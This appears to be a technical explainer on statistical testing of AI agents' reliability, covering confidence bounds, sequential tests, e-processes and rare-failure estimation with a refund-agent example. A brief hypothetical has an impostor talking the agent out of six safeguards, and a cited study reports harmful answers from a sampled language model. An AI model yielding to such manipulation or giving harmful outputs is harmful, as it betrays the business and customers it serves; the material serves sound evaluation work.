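Averages are harder to estimate than probabilities because a rare, very large value can dominate them. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with a model equivalent to one in which one conversation in 1,000 costs £1,000 and the others cost nothing, so the average cost is £1. A sample of 500 conversations has a 61 percent chance of containing no expensive one. Every recorded cost is then zero, and the normal interval runs from £0 to £0. Budde and colleagues measured the normal interval's coverage for samples of this size at about 0.39 instead of the claimed 0.95.

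No statistical method can solve this without further information. However many conversations the shop has recorded, a rarer one that has not yet occurred could be expensive enough to raise the average by any amount. The shop can rule this out only if it knows an upper limit on the cost of a single conversation.

If every value lies between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval with half-width

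(b − a) × √(ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2n))

This is Okamoto's half-width multiplied by the range of possible values. With a limit of £1,000 and 500 conversations, it comes to about £61. If the sample contained no expensive conversation, the shop could say only that the average cost is between nothing and £61. To get within £1, it would need more than 1.8 million conversations, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the range.

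Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) instead when the number of runs, n, is fixed. Let F(x) be the probability that a run's value is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of recorded runs whose value is at most x. Under DKW, the probability that F̂ differs from F by more than ε at one or more values of x is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is the same limit as before, but it holds for every x at once.

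The interval for the average runs from the lowest to the highest average that the inequality allows. To find the lower end, the tester replaces the highest fraction ε of the recorded values with a and takes the average. To find the upper end, the tester replaces the lowest fraction ε with b and takes the average.

Suppose costs are between £0 and £10, and all 500 recorded conversations cost £2. Then ε is still about 0.061, and Hoeffding's interval runs from £1.39 to £2.61. DKW gives a lower bound of £1.88 by moving 6.1 percent of the values down to £0, and an upper bound of £2.49 by moving 6.1 percent up to £10. This interval is half as wide as Hoeffding's, which is the largest improvement possible. The DKW interval is never wider, because it always lies within Hoeffding's.

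Budde and colleagues tested how much soundness matters in practice by applying these methods to 44 expected-reward problems from a standard collection of models, most of them communication protocols. They repeated each estimate 5,000 times at a claimed confidence of 0.95 and counted how often the interval contained the reference value. The first four methods below used 1,000 runs per estimate, while the Chow-Robbins method determined the number of runs itself.

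| Method | Problems with coverage below 0.95 | Shortfall too large to be chance | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval | 31 | 10 | 0.908 |
| Student's t interval | 32 | 9 | 0.902 |
| Hoeffding | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| DKW | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Chow-Robbins | 24 | 16 | 0.723 |

With a fixed number of runs, the normal interval's coverage was usually close to the intended 95%, averaging 0.946. The Chow-Robbins method averaged 0.937, but on its worst problem its interval missed the true value more than one time in four, instead of one in twenty. A user who ran the tool once on that problem would have seen no sign of the error.

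However, the sound methods could give very wide intervals or take a long time to run. One model in Budde and colleagues' detailed results counts the draws needed to complete a set of coupons, and its true average is 5.96. The normal interval had a half-width of about 0.15, while the DKW interval had one of 4.53, which is almost useless. The limit on the largest value was far above anything likely to occur, which makes both sound methods less precise. When the user set the precision instead, Hoeffding's method failed to finish within ten minutes on 39 of the 44 problems. For averages, a tight limit on the largest value can matter as much as a large sample.

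Engineers can often derive a limit from the system's design. If a conversation has at most 40 steps and no step can cost more than £0.10, the total cannot exceed £4. Without a limit on the number of steps, the total may have no largest possible value. Budde and colleagues prove that an interval is still possible in principle for a finite Markov chain, but the calculation can require paths hundreds of millions of steps long for a model with five states. Their practical alternative gives only a lower limit on the average. It sets the largest values, which make up a fraction ε of all values, to zero. In their tests, the gap between this limit and the true average shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in runs. A lower limit on the average cost can show that an agent is too expensive, but it cannot show that the agent is affordable.

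The shop may care more about its expensive conversations than about the average. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses DKW to estimate quantiles, such as the cost that 95 percent of conversations stay below, and conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst cases. Estimating a quantile does not require a known limit on the largest cost. With 18,445 conversations and 95 percent confidence, the true 95th percentile lies between the 94th and 96th percentiles of the recorded costs.

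## Testing whether a probability clears a threshold

Suppose the shop will deploy its agent if at least 95 percent of conversations follow the refund rule. If the agent breaks the rule in half of them, a handful of conversations is enough to reject it, though too few to show whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. A sequential test therefore checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Its stopping limits account for checking repeatedly.

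### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the best-known test of this kind, and Younes and Simmons built their model checking procedure on it. The test compares how well two specific values of p predict the results. The shop's question instead involves two ranges, "at least 0.95" and "below 0.95", which meet at the threshold. Younes and Simmons put a gap between them, called the indifference region, which runs from θ − δ to θ + δ. With θ = 0.95 and δ = 0.02, the test compares p₀ = 0.97, a good agent, with p₁ = 0.93, a bad one. If the true p lies between these values, the shop tolerates either verdict.

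After n runs, of which x passed, the likelihood ratio is the probability of these results at p₁ divided by their probability at p₀:

R = [p₁^x × (1 − p₁)^(n−x)] / [p₀^x × (1 − p₀)^(n−x)]

A large ratio favours p₁, the bad agent. After each run the tester applies three rules:

- If R ≥ (1 − β)/α, reject the agent.
- If R ≤ β/(1 − α), accept the agent.
- Otherwise, record another run.

With α = β = 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.93/0.97, or about 0.959, and each failure multiplies it by 0.07/0.03, or about 2.33. The shop accepts the agent after 70 straight passes, which bring the ratio down to 0.0525, just below 1/19. It rejects the agent after four straight failures, which bring the ratio up to 29.6. One failure cancels about 20 passes, so an agent needs 91 passes for acceptance if it fails once and 111 if it fails twice.

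Younes and Simmons define the ratio the same way, but their 2002 paper swaps the two acceptance rules. A test that follows the rules as printed would reject the agent after seventy straight passes.

The limits keep the chance of a wrong rejection small because every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable at p = 0.93 as at p = 0.97. Together these sequences have a probability of at most 1 at p = 0.93, so their probability at p = 0.97 is at most 1/19, or 5.3 percent. This is slightly more than the 5 percent the shop asked for, because Wald's limits ignore how far the last run carries the ratio past them. Limits of 20 and 1/20 would remove the excess, but acceptance would then take 72 straight passes instead of 70.

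The same argument limits false acceptance at p = 0.93. An agent with p above 0.97 is even less likely to fail the test than one at 0.97, and an agent with p below 0.93 is even less likely to pass than one at 0.93. The error limits therefore hold for each value of p outside the indifference region.

### Why runs multiply near the threshold

The number of runs depends on how quickly the ratio moves towards one of its limits. If p is well above 0.95, passes push the ratio down faster than failures push it up. If p is close to 0.95, the two nearly cancel, and the ratio wanders until chance carries it to a limit. Wald's approximate formula for the average number of runs, which again ignores the overshoot, gives these values for the shop's test and for one with a region a tenth as wide:

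| True p | Average runs, δ = 0.02 | Average runs, δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 700 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 870 |
| 0.97 | 170 | 1,750 |
| 0.95 | 240 | 25,700 |
| 0.93 | 130 | 1,750 |

Narrowing the indifference region by a factor of ten makes each run move the logarithm of the likelihood ratio about a tenth as far. The test then needs ten times as many runs for an agent whose probability is well away from the threshold. At the threshold it needs about a hundred times as many, because the logarithm there moves like a random walk, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance it has to cover. Tightening the error limits adds far fewer runs, since the number of runs depends only on the logarithms of those limits.

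Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer runs on average when p is exactly p₀ or p₁. Zuliani and colleagues point out that this does not hold for other values of p, where the average can exceed the size of the best fixed sample. In the shop's example with α = β = 0.001, the average peaks at about 1,340 runs, while a fixed sample of roughly 1,100 would meet the same error limits.

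*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) compared seven tests by applying each 1,000 times to simulated passes and failures. With a threshold of 0.5, a true p of 0.6 and error limits of 5 percent, Wald's test needed 37 runs on average when the indifference region was set by δ = 0.1. A fixed-size test with the same region needed 64. A test based on a normal confidence interval needed 258, but when p was too close to the threshold, it protected the user from a wrong verdict by usually ending without one.

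Wald's test always gives a verdict, so a careless choice of δ can mislead. When Reijsbergen and colleagues placed p only 0.001 from the threshold and chose a much larger δ, the test was right about half the time. Current tools leave the choice to the user. In PRISM, for example, the user sets δ and a single error probability, which is used as both α and β. A shop that does not want to deploy an agent with p = 0.94 should not choose an indifference region that extends down to 0.93.

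### The Bayesian test

Zuliani and colleagues avoid the indifference region by treating the unknown p as a random quantity. The tester first expresses an opinion about p as a probability distribution, the prior, and then updates it with the results. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a prior from the Beta family. The density of Beta(a, b) at a value u is proportional to u^(a−1) × (1 − u)^(b−1). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 alike, and larger values of a and b concentrate the prior around a/(a + b).
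2. Record a run and update the distribution. The probability of x passes and n − x failures is proportional to u^x × (1 − u)^(n−x). Multiplying this by the prior gives another Beta distribution, Beta(a + x, b + n − x), called the posterior.
3. Compute the posterior odds that p is above θ. If F(θ) is the posterior probability that p is below θ, the odds are (1 − F(θ))/F(θ).
4. Divide by the prior odds. The result is the Bayes factor B, which measures how much better "p is above θ" predicted the results than "p is below θ", averaged over the prior within each hypothesis.
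5. Accept the agent if B is above a chosen limit T, reject it if B is below 1/T, and otherwise return to step 2.

Here a large value favours the agent, whereas in Wald's test a large ratio counts against it.

Suppose the shop uses a uniform prior, θ = 0.95 and T = 20. The prior probability that p is above 0.95 is 0.05, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. After 14 straight passes the posterior is Beta(15, 1), and F(0.95) is 0.95^15, or 0.463. The posterior odds are 0.537/0.463, or about 1.16. Dividing by the prior odds gives a Bayes factor of 22, which exceeds T, so the shop accepts the agent.

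This is a fifth of the number of passes that Wald's test required, and the shop has learned little from them. The posterior probability that p is above 0.95 is 54 percent, up from 5 percent. The odds would be 22 to 1 only if the shop had initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely, which means putting half of its prior belief into the narrow range from 0.95 to 1.

### Bayesian interval estimation

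The same updating also gives an estimate of p. Zuliani and colleagues let the user choose a half-width ε and a probability c. After each run, their algorithm computes the posterior mean, (x + a)/(n + a + b), and centers an interval of half-width ε on it. If the interval extends past 0 or 1, the algorithm shifts it to fit within [0, 1]. It then computes the posterior probability that p lies in the interval and stops once this exceeds c. They prove that the algorithm eventually stops with probability 1.

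A Bayesian interval with c = 0.99 contains p with probability 0.99, given the observed runs and the prior. Unlike a confidence level, this probability applies to the particular interval computed. However, it depends on the prior and does not guarantee how often the procedure succeeds for any particular value of p.

### The fuel-controller study

Zuliani and colleagues tried both methods on a model that comes with the engineering software Simulink and represents a petrol engine's fuel controller. The controller reads several sensors and is designed to keep the air-to-fuel ratio at 14.6. If one sensor fails, the controller compensates by supplying more fuel. If two or more fail at once, it shuts the engine down because it can no longer control the ratio reliably.

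The researchers added random faults to three sensors, which measure exhaust oxygen, engine speed and air pressure. Each fault lasted one second. The requirement was that the fuel flow should never stay at zero for a whole second during the first 100 seconds:

¬F≤100 G≤1 (fuel flow = 0)

They tested this against thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99, using a uniform prior and T = 1,000, which by their theorem limits both error probabilities to 0.001. They also estimated p with ε = 0.01 and c = 0.99. The first column gives the average number of seconds between faults in each of the three sensors.

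| Fault intervals | Estimate of p | Verdict for θ = 0.9 | Verdict for θ = 0.99 | Runs for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 8 | 0.356 | rejected after 8 | rejected after 2 | 15,205 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0.853 | rejected after 710 | rejected after 8 | 8,331 |
| 20, 10, 20 | 0.984 | accepted after 44 | rejected after 1,626 | 1,121 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 0.996 | accepted after 44 | accepted after 239 | 227 |

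For θ = 0.9, the test needed the most runs, 710, when the estimate was closest to the threshold. For θ = 0.99, it needed the most runs, 1,626 and 239, for the two configurations with estimates about 0.006 from the threshold. The longest test took 67 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. The statistics took about one second of that, and simulation took almost all the rest.

In a second experiment, the researchers used priors concentrated around the true probability. The 710 runs fell to 255, but the 1,626 runs fell only to 1,463. The researchers had obtained these priors from their own estimation algorithm, and the lower counts exclude the runs used for the estimate.

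For the most reliable configuration, estimation needed 227 runs, whereas the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound requires 23,026 according to Zuliani and colleagues. Their figure matches the one-sided formula, ln(1/(1 − c))/(2ε²), which limits errors in only one direction. An interval with an upper and a lower end requires the two-sided formula, which gives 26,492 runs.

Both comparisons overstate the Bayesian method's advantage, because the Chernoff-Hoeffding bound is loose. A sample planned with Clopper-Pearson intervals would need about 16,700 runs at most. In separate simulations with p = 0.5, the Bayesian algorithm needed almost the same number, 16,582 on average. It has a real advantage when p is near 0 or 1, because it adapts the number of runs to the results. The 227 runs are exactly what it needs when every run passes, and the interval is then 0.98 to 1.

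### What each error rate means

Zuliani and colleagues prove their limit of 1/T with nearly the same argument as Wald's. Every sequence that ends in acceptance is at least T times as probable if p is above θ as if it is below, so the total probability of false acceptance is at most 1/T. Because p can take many values below θ, the proof averages each sequence's probability over those values, weighted by the prior. The Bayesian limit therefore applies to the average probability of error for bad agents drawn at random from the prior, whereas Wald's applies to each bad agent.

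The difference is large in the shop's example, where 14 straight passes are enough for acceptance. The uniform prior includes agents that follow the rule in 10, 30 or 50 percent of conversations, and these almost never pass 14 times in a row. They keep the average low. Agents just below the threshold do much worse than the average:

- With p = 0.949, an agent passes its first 14 conversations with a probability of 48 percent.
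- With p = 0.93, the probability is still 36 percent, whereas Wald's test would accept this agent at most about 5 percent of the time.
- Averaged over the whole prior below 0.95, the probability is 3.3 percent, within the limit of 5 percent.

These figures include only immediate acceptance, so the full probability of error is higher. Wald's test would also accept the agent with p = 0.949 fairly often, but the user can see this in advance from the indifference region.

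A larger T reduces the problem without removing it. In the fuel-controller study, acceptance after 239 runs at θ = 0.99 required every run to pass. A controller with p = 0.989 would have a 7 percent chance of doing this, about seventy times the stated error limit of 0.001. The verdict may still be correct, since the estimate for that configuration was 0.996, but the limit does not describe the chance of wrongly accepting a controller just below the threshold.

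The interval has a similar weakness. If p is just below 0.98, there is a 1 percent chance that the first 227 runs all pass, and the algorithm then reports an interval that excludes p. That outcome alone accounts for the entire 1 percent chance of error that a user might expect from c = 0.99, and other misleading outcomes add to it.

Reijsbergen and colleagues say that the prior affects the Bayesian test's correctness as well as its speed. Zuliani and colleagues stress that the limit 1/T is the same for every prior, but the average it limits depends on the prior. If the shop spreads its prior evenly over 0.9 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, acceptance takes 58 straight passes instead of 14. An agent with p = 0.949 then has a 4.8 percent chance of being accepted without a failure, instead of 48 percent.

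### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can object that Wald's guarantee has the wrong form for a decision, because the shop wants to know how likely an accepted agent is to be bad, and β is not that probability. Suppose a supplier submits 1,000 agents, of which 990 have p = 0.93 and 10 have p = 0.97. A test with error rates of 5 percent accepts about 50 of the bad agents and 9 or 10 of the good ones, so more than four in five accepted agents are bad. Younes and Simmons blur the distinction between error rates and this kind of probability when they write some of their guarantees as the probability of a hypothesis given the verdict, which can't be calculated without a prior.

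Zuliani and colleagues add that their test addresses the original question, whether p is above or below θ. These are composite hypotheses, meaning that each covers a range of values. Wald's test replaces them with two single values and asks the user to choose the gap between them, which is also a matter of judgement. They argue that runs usually take little enough computation to collect the evidence needed to outweigh a poor prior, unless that prior gives zero probability to the region where p really lies. They found a uniform prior adequate for practical purposes. But a sequential test may stop before the evidence has outweighed the prior, as the 14 passes show.

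Stopping early does not by itself distort Bayesian odds. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) reports simulations in which each experiment's true effect was drawn from the prior and stopping depended on the results. Among experiments that ended with a given Bayes factor, the ratio of those generated under one hypothesis to those generated under the other was almost exactly that factor. This held for several stopping rules, including one based on a conventional significance test, and for a composite hypothesis. If the shop tested thousands of agents whose values of p followed its prior, its posterior odds would also be right on average.

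The dispute then depends on whether anyone believes the prior. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeated this kind of simulation but fixed the true effect at one plausible value. Each experiment stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. In experiments that stopped early, the odds were now significantly higher, on average, than the ratio that actually occurred. The discrepancy was much smaller with a fixed number of observations.

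De Heide and Grünwald accept that people can ignore the stopping rule if their prior is sincere, meaning that they would bet on it. One popular default prior for a coin makes an extreme bias, within 0.01 of 0 or 1, about ten times as probable as a bias between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would take a bet that is favourable under it, in which they win 11 cents if the bias is extreme and lose 100 if it is in the middle range. Most refused. A uniform prior similarly commits the shop to risking 19 to win 1 on a bet that its agent falls short of 95 percent. A shop that had already tested and improved the agent would probably refuse that bet.

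Some Bayes factors do control the error for every value of p. De Heide and Grünwald explain that this always holds when the hypothesis at risk of false rejection is a single value, such as p = 0.95. It also holds for certain composite hypotheses with a mathematical symmetry that the pass-or-fail model lacks. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that such tests are usually conservative in practice, so violations are hard to demonstrate by experiment. The shop's example is an exception because its prior puts so much weight on very bad agents.

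### Tests that allow continuous inspection

Anytime-valid methods keep their error limit for every p, even if the tester checks the results after each run and stops for any reason. They use the same kind of gamble as confidence sequences, but the gambler bets against the claim that p is at most 0.95. If the gambler predicts a pass rate of 0.98, each pass multiplies the money by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The average multiplier is 1 when p is exactly 0.95 and falls below 1 when p is lower, so the gambler makes no profit on average if the claim is true.

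The gambler's chance of turning £1 into £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20 for every p up to 0.95. Statisticians call this limit Ville's inequality, and it holds because the gambler's average final amount cannot exceed the initial £1. The shop can accept the agent once the gambler has £20, without using an indifference region.

The gambler's money is an example of an e-process. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. An e-process is a running series of e-values that keeps this property no matter when the tester stops. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes e-values as related to the p-values of conventional statistics. Testers can combine e-values from successive rounds by multiplying them, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains.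 P-values, by contrast, lose their guarantee when the decision to continue depends on earlier results.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that even a valid e-process can have no power at all if it is poorly designed. If the gambler always predicts 0.98 and the true p is 0.96, the losses from failures outweigh the gains from passes, and the gambler's money tends towards zero even though the agent should be accepted. Always predicting 1 would get the agent accepted after only 59 straight passes, but a single failure would lose all the money.

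The remedy is to predict each outcome from the earlier results, as in confidence sequences. Kueffner and colleagues identify this as the crucial difference from Wald's test. One of their versions averages the bets over a Beta distribution and updates that distribution after each run, exactly as in the Bayesian test. This gives a Bayes factor that tests one candidate value of p at a time. The shop accepts the agent only after ruling out every value up to 0.95, including the true value if the agent is bad. The prior now affects how soon the test ends but not the error limit.

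This protection takes more runs, as the number of straight passes required for acceptance shows:

| Test of whether p is above 0.95 | Straight passes needed | Where the 5 percent limit on false acceptance applies |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor, uniform prior, T = 20 | 14 | on average over p below 0.95 |
| Wald's test, δ = 0.02 | 70 | approximately, for every p up to 0.93 |
| Bets on a pass rate of 0.98 | 97 | for every p up to 0.95 |
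| Bets averaged over a uniform prior | 158 | for every p up to 0.95 |

The last test eventually accepts any agent with p above 0.95, a property that *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) calls power one. An agent with p = 0.96 would typically need several thousand conversations. In 2014, Reijsbergen and colleagues found that two older tests that needed no indifference region also required many runs. They took about 380 and 1,170 runs in the comparison where Wald's test took 37. When p was 0.001 from the threshold, one of them almost never finished within the 60-second limit.

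The shop can stop such a test without a verdict and resume it later, which is often more useful than a forced answer. It can also reduce the number of runs by choosing its bets well. Kueffner and colleagues found that methods built from hypothesis tests needed the fewest samples of those they compared, and suggest that a prior based on real knowledge may do even better. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) instead lowers the limit the evidence must reach, since the general limit of 1/α can be stricter than necessary. It simulates the e-process many times under the hypothesis and sets the limit at a high quantile of the results.

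Researchers already apply these tests to language models. In *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), a model answers the same question repeatedly, and an e-process tests whether the probability of a particular answer exceeds a threshold. The system can stop generating once the test certifies an answer. The bets may depend in any way on a second model's scores of the responses, provided that each bet is fixed before the next response arrives. Poor scores can slow the test but cannot invalidate the certificate. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also uses e-processes to decide when a model can stop reasoning about a problem.

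The shop's bets still assume that runs are independent, but ten conversations with the same customer may not be. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* extends the approach to data that arrive in such groups. The shop could also place one bet per customer, using a randomly chosen conversation.

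## Failures too rare to see by plain sampling

An agent that meets the shop's 95 percent threshold may break the refund rule in one conversation out of twenty. For a worse failure, such as sending one customer's address and card details to another, the shop might want a rate below one in a million. At that rate, any sample of practical size will probably contain no failures.

### What a clean record proves

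Let f be the probability that a run fails, so f = 1 − p. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. If this is below 5 percent for some value of f, a clean record rules that value out at 95 percent confidence. The limit is the value at which (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small, so the limit is roughly 3/n. The exact limit is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval. After 5,000 clean conversations, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 6 conversations in 10,000. To get below one in a million, it needs about three million clean conversations, which cost $9 million at $3 each.

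Even a very good agent can fail this test. If f is one in ten million, a tenth of what the shop allows, the agent still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in three million runs. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7 million runs.

Estimating such a small probability is harder still. The 9,701 runs that guarantee a half-width of 0.01 would almost certainly produce no failures, whether f is one in a million or one in a billion. The estimate would be zero either way, which is very accurate in absolute terms. But over a billion conversations, an agent with the higher failure rate would fail about 1,000 times, and one with the lower rate about once.

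Relative error, the error divided by f, captures this difference. For plain sampling, it is typically about 1/√(nf), where nf is the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if f is one in a million.

### The limits of testing for ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They consider this reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

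In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement. A system with a 10^-9 probability of failing on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies.

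Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first bug was fixed and 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight controller that handles ten inputs per second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^-15. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test input takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 1.3 years.

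Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for t hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of surviving another t hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty, although the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate the most critical software.

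One reply is that engineers have evidence besides tests, such as design reviews, proofs about individual parts and the record of similar products. Conservative Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results without requiring a full prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

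Suppose the evidence justifies 90 percent confidence that f is at most one in ten million, and the shop wants 95 percent confidence that it is at most one in a million. The least favourable prior puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly one in ten million and 10 percent just above one in a million, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. Clean runs must raise the odds in favour of the lower rate from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. This takes about 830,000 runs instead of three million. If the initial confidence is only 50 percent, the shop needs 3.3 million runs.

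The saving therefore depends on evidence that is already almost strong enough, and a short test adds very little. In this example, 5,000 clean runs raise the confidence from 90 percent to 90.04 percent. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that software developers can usually justify such strong initial beliefs. Even if a development method had produced ten ultra-reliable products in ten attempts, they calculate a one-in-twelve chance that the next product would fall short.

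### Driverless cars

Driverless cars illustrate the limits of real-world testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. According to GlobalSpec, Paddock said that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

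Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo (2026) reported that over the first 220 million miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities.

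Deaths, however, are too rare to estimate their rate well from 271.3 million miles. At the RAND benchmark, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's true rate were 82 percent lower, the expected number would be about 0.5. Even with no deaths, the 95 percent upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark. Waymo also reports 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but that category does not give a separate rate for deaths.

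The choice of benchmark also matters. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, so a rate for all roads may be the wrong comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds that human drivers and robotaxi companies report crashes under different rules, and that companies do not have to disclose their mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily.

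Kalra and Paddock argued that test-driving could not demonstrate that self-driving cars were safe before they were released to the public. Waymo accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers, so its record does not refute their argument.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the sample and then corrects for the change. Suppose an impostor can obtain a refund only by talking the agent out of six safeguards, one after another. The agent gives way at each safeguard with probability 0.1, so f = 0.1^6, or one in a million. The tester does not know this total and estimates it as follows:

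1. Change the system so that it fails more often. Here the tester raises the probability of giving way from 0.1 to 0.5 at every safeguard.
2. Run the changed system and record the failures. About one run in 64 now fails, because 0.5^6 = 1/64.
3. Give each failing run a weight, which is its probability in the original system divided by its probability in the changed one. Here the weight is (0.1/0.5)^6, or 0.000064.
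4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs, including those that passed.

In 6,400 runs, about 100 fail. Their weights add up to 0.0064, and dividing by 6,400 gives an estimated failure probability of one in a million. The typical relative error is about 10 percent. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to match that.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the agent can fail in a way the tester has not thought of. Suppose that in another nine conversations per million, the agent keeps the first safeguard but still leaks a refund. The true f is then ten in a million. The changed system keeps the first safeguard less often, so 6,400 runs have only about a 3 percent chance of including such a leak. The tester will usually report one in a million, a tenth of the true value, and the 100 recorded failures will make that estimate look precise. If a leak does appear, its weight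 of 1.8 raises the estimate to almost 30 times the true value. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single estimate will be far too low or far too high.

The tester must be able to change the system's probabilities and calculate how likely each failing run was before and after the change. For a language model, the tester needs access to the probabilities of its words, and usually to the model itself.

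### Importance splitting

Importance splitting leaves the system's probabilities alone and concentrates on runs that have already come part of the way towards failure:

1. Define levels of progress towards the failure. Here the level is the number of safeguards the agent has abandoned.
2. Start 1,000 conversations and save the complete state of each one that reaches the first level.
3. Start 1,000 continuations from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random choices, and save those that reach the next level.
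4. Repeat until the last level, which is the failure itself, and multiply the shares that succeeded at each stage.

If the six shares are 0.108, 0.095, 0.112, 0.090, 0.104 and 0.101, the estimate is their product, about 1.09 in a million. The tester has run 6,000 partial conversations. The typical relative error is about 23 percent at best, and it grows if many continuations start from a few unrepresentative states.

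Researchers call this version Fixed Effort. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) contrasts it with RESTART, which splits a run when it reaches a higher level and merges the copies when they fall back below a certain level.

Splitting does not require the tester to know the system's probabilities, but the tester must be able to save and restore everything that affects the rest of the run. For the refund agent, that includes the conversation, the order database and a simulated customer. The tester also needs an importance function, which assigns higher numbers to states from which failure is more likely, and a poorly chosen function wastes the effort. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that earlier automatic methods do not work well when a failure depends on an unlikely timing of events, and proposes a function that takes the system's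 timers into account. If an agent fails in one step without warning, there may be no useful levels.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual input or because it makes an unlucky random choice on an ordinary one. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied unusual inputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three very small models with one to four layers, and drew inputs from eight artificial distributions in which each token (a word or part of a word) was independent of the others. A model "failed" when it ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to get reference values for the failure probabilities. They then tested estimation methods on tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, allowing only 65,536 model calls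 per estimate.

Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that favoured the target token. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), needed no search. It split the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs into two parts and recombined them as if the parts were independent, turning n inputs into n² artificial samples. Importance sampling performed better overall, but its estimate is zero unless it finds an input that triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton illustrate this problem with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate if the function is treated as random.

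Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same small models. They defined the levels by how close the target token came to being ranked first, and searched the space of internal activations instead of searching for text. On the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. Splitting's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered across tokens. The method assumes that activations follow a simple distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

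Other researchers fix the input and study the model's random choices. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

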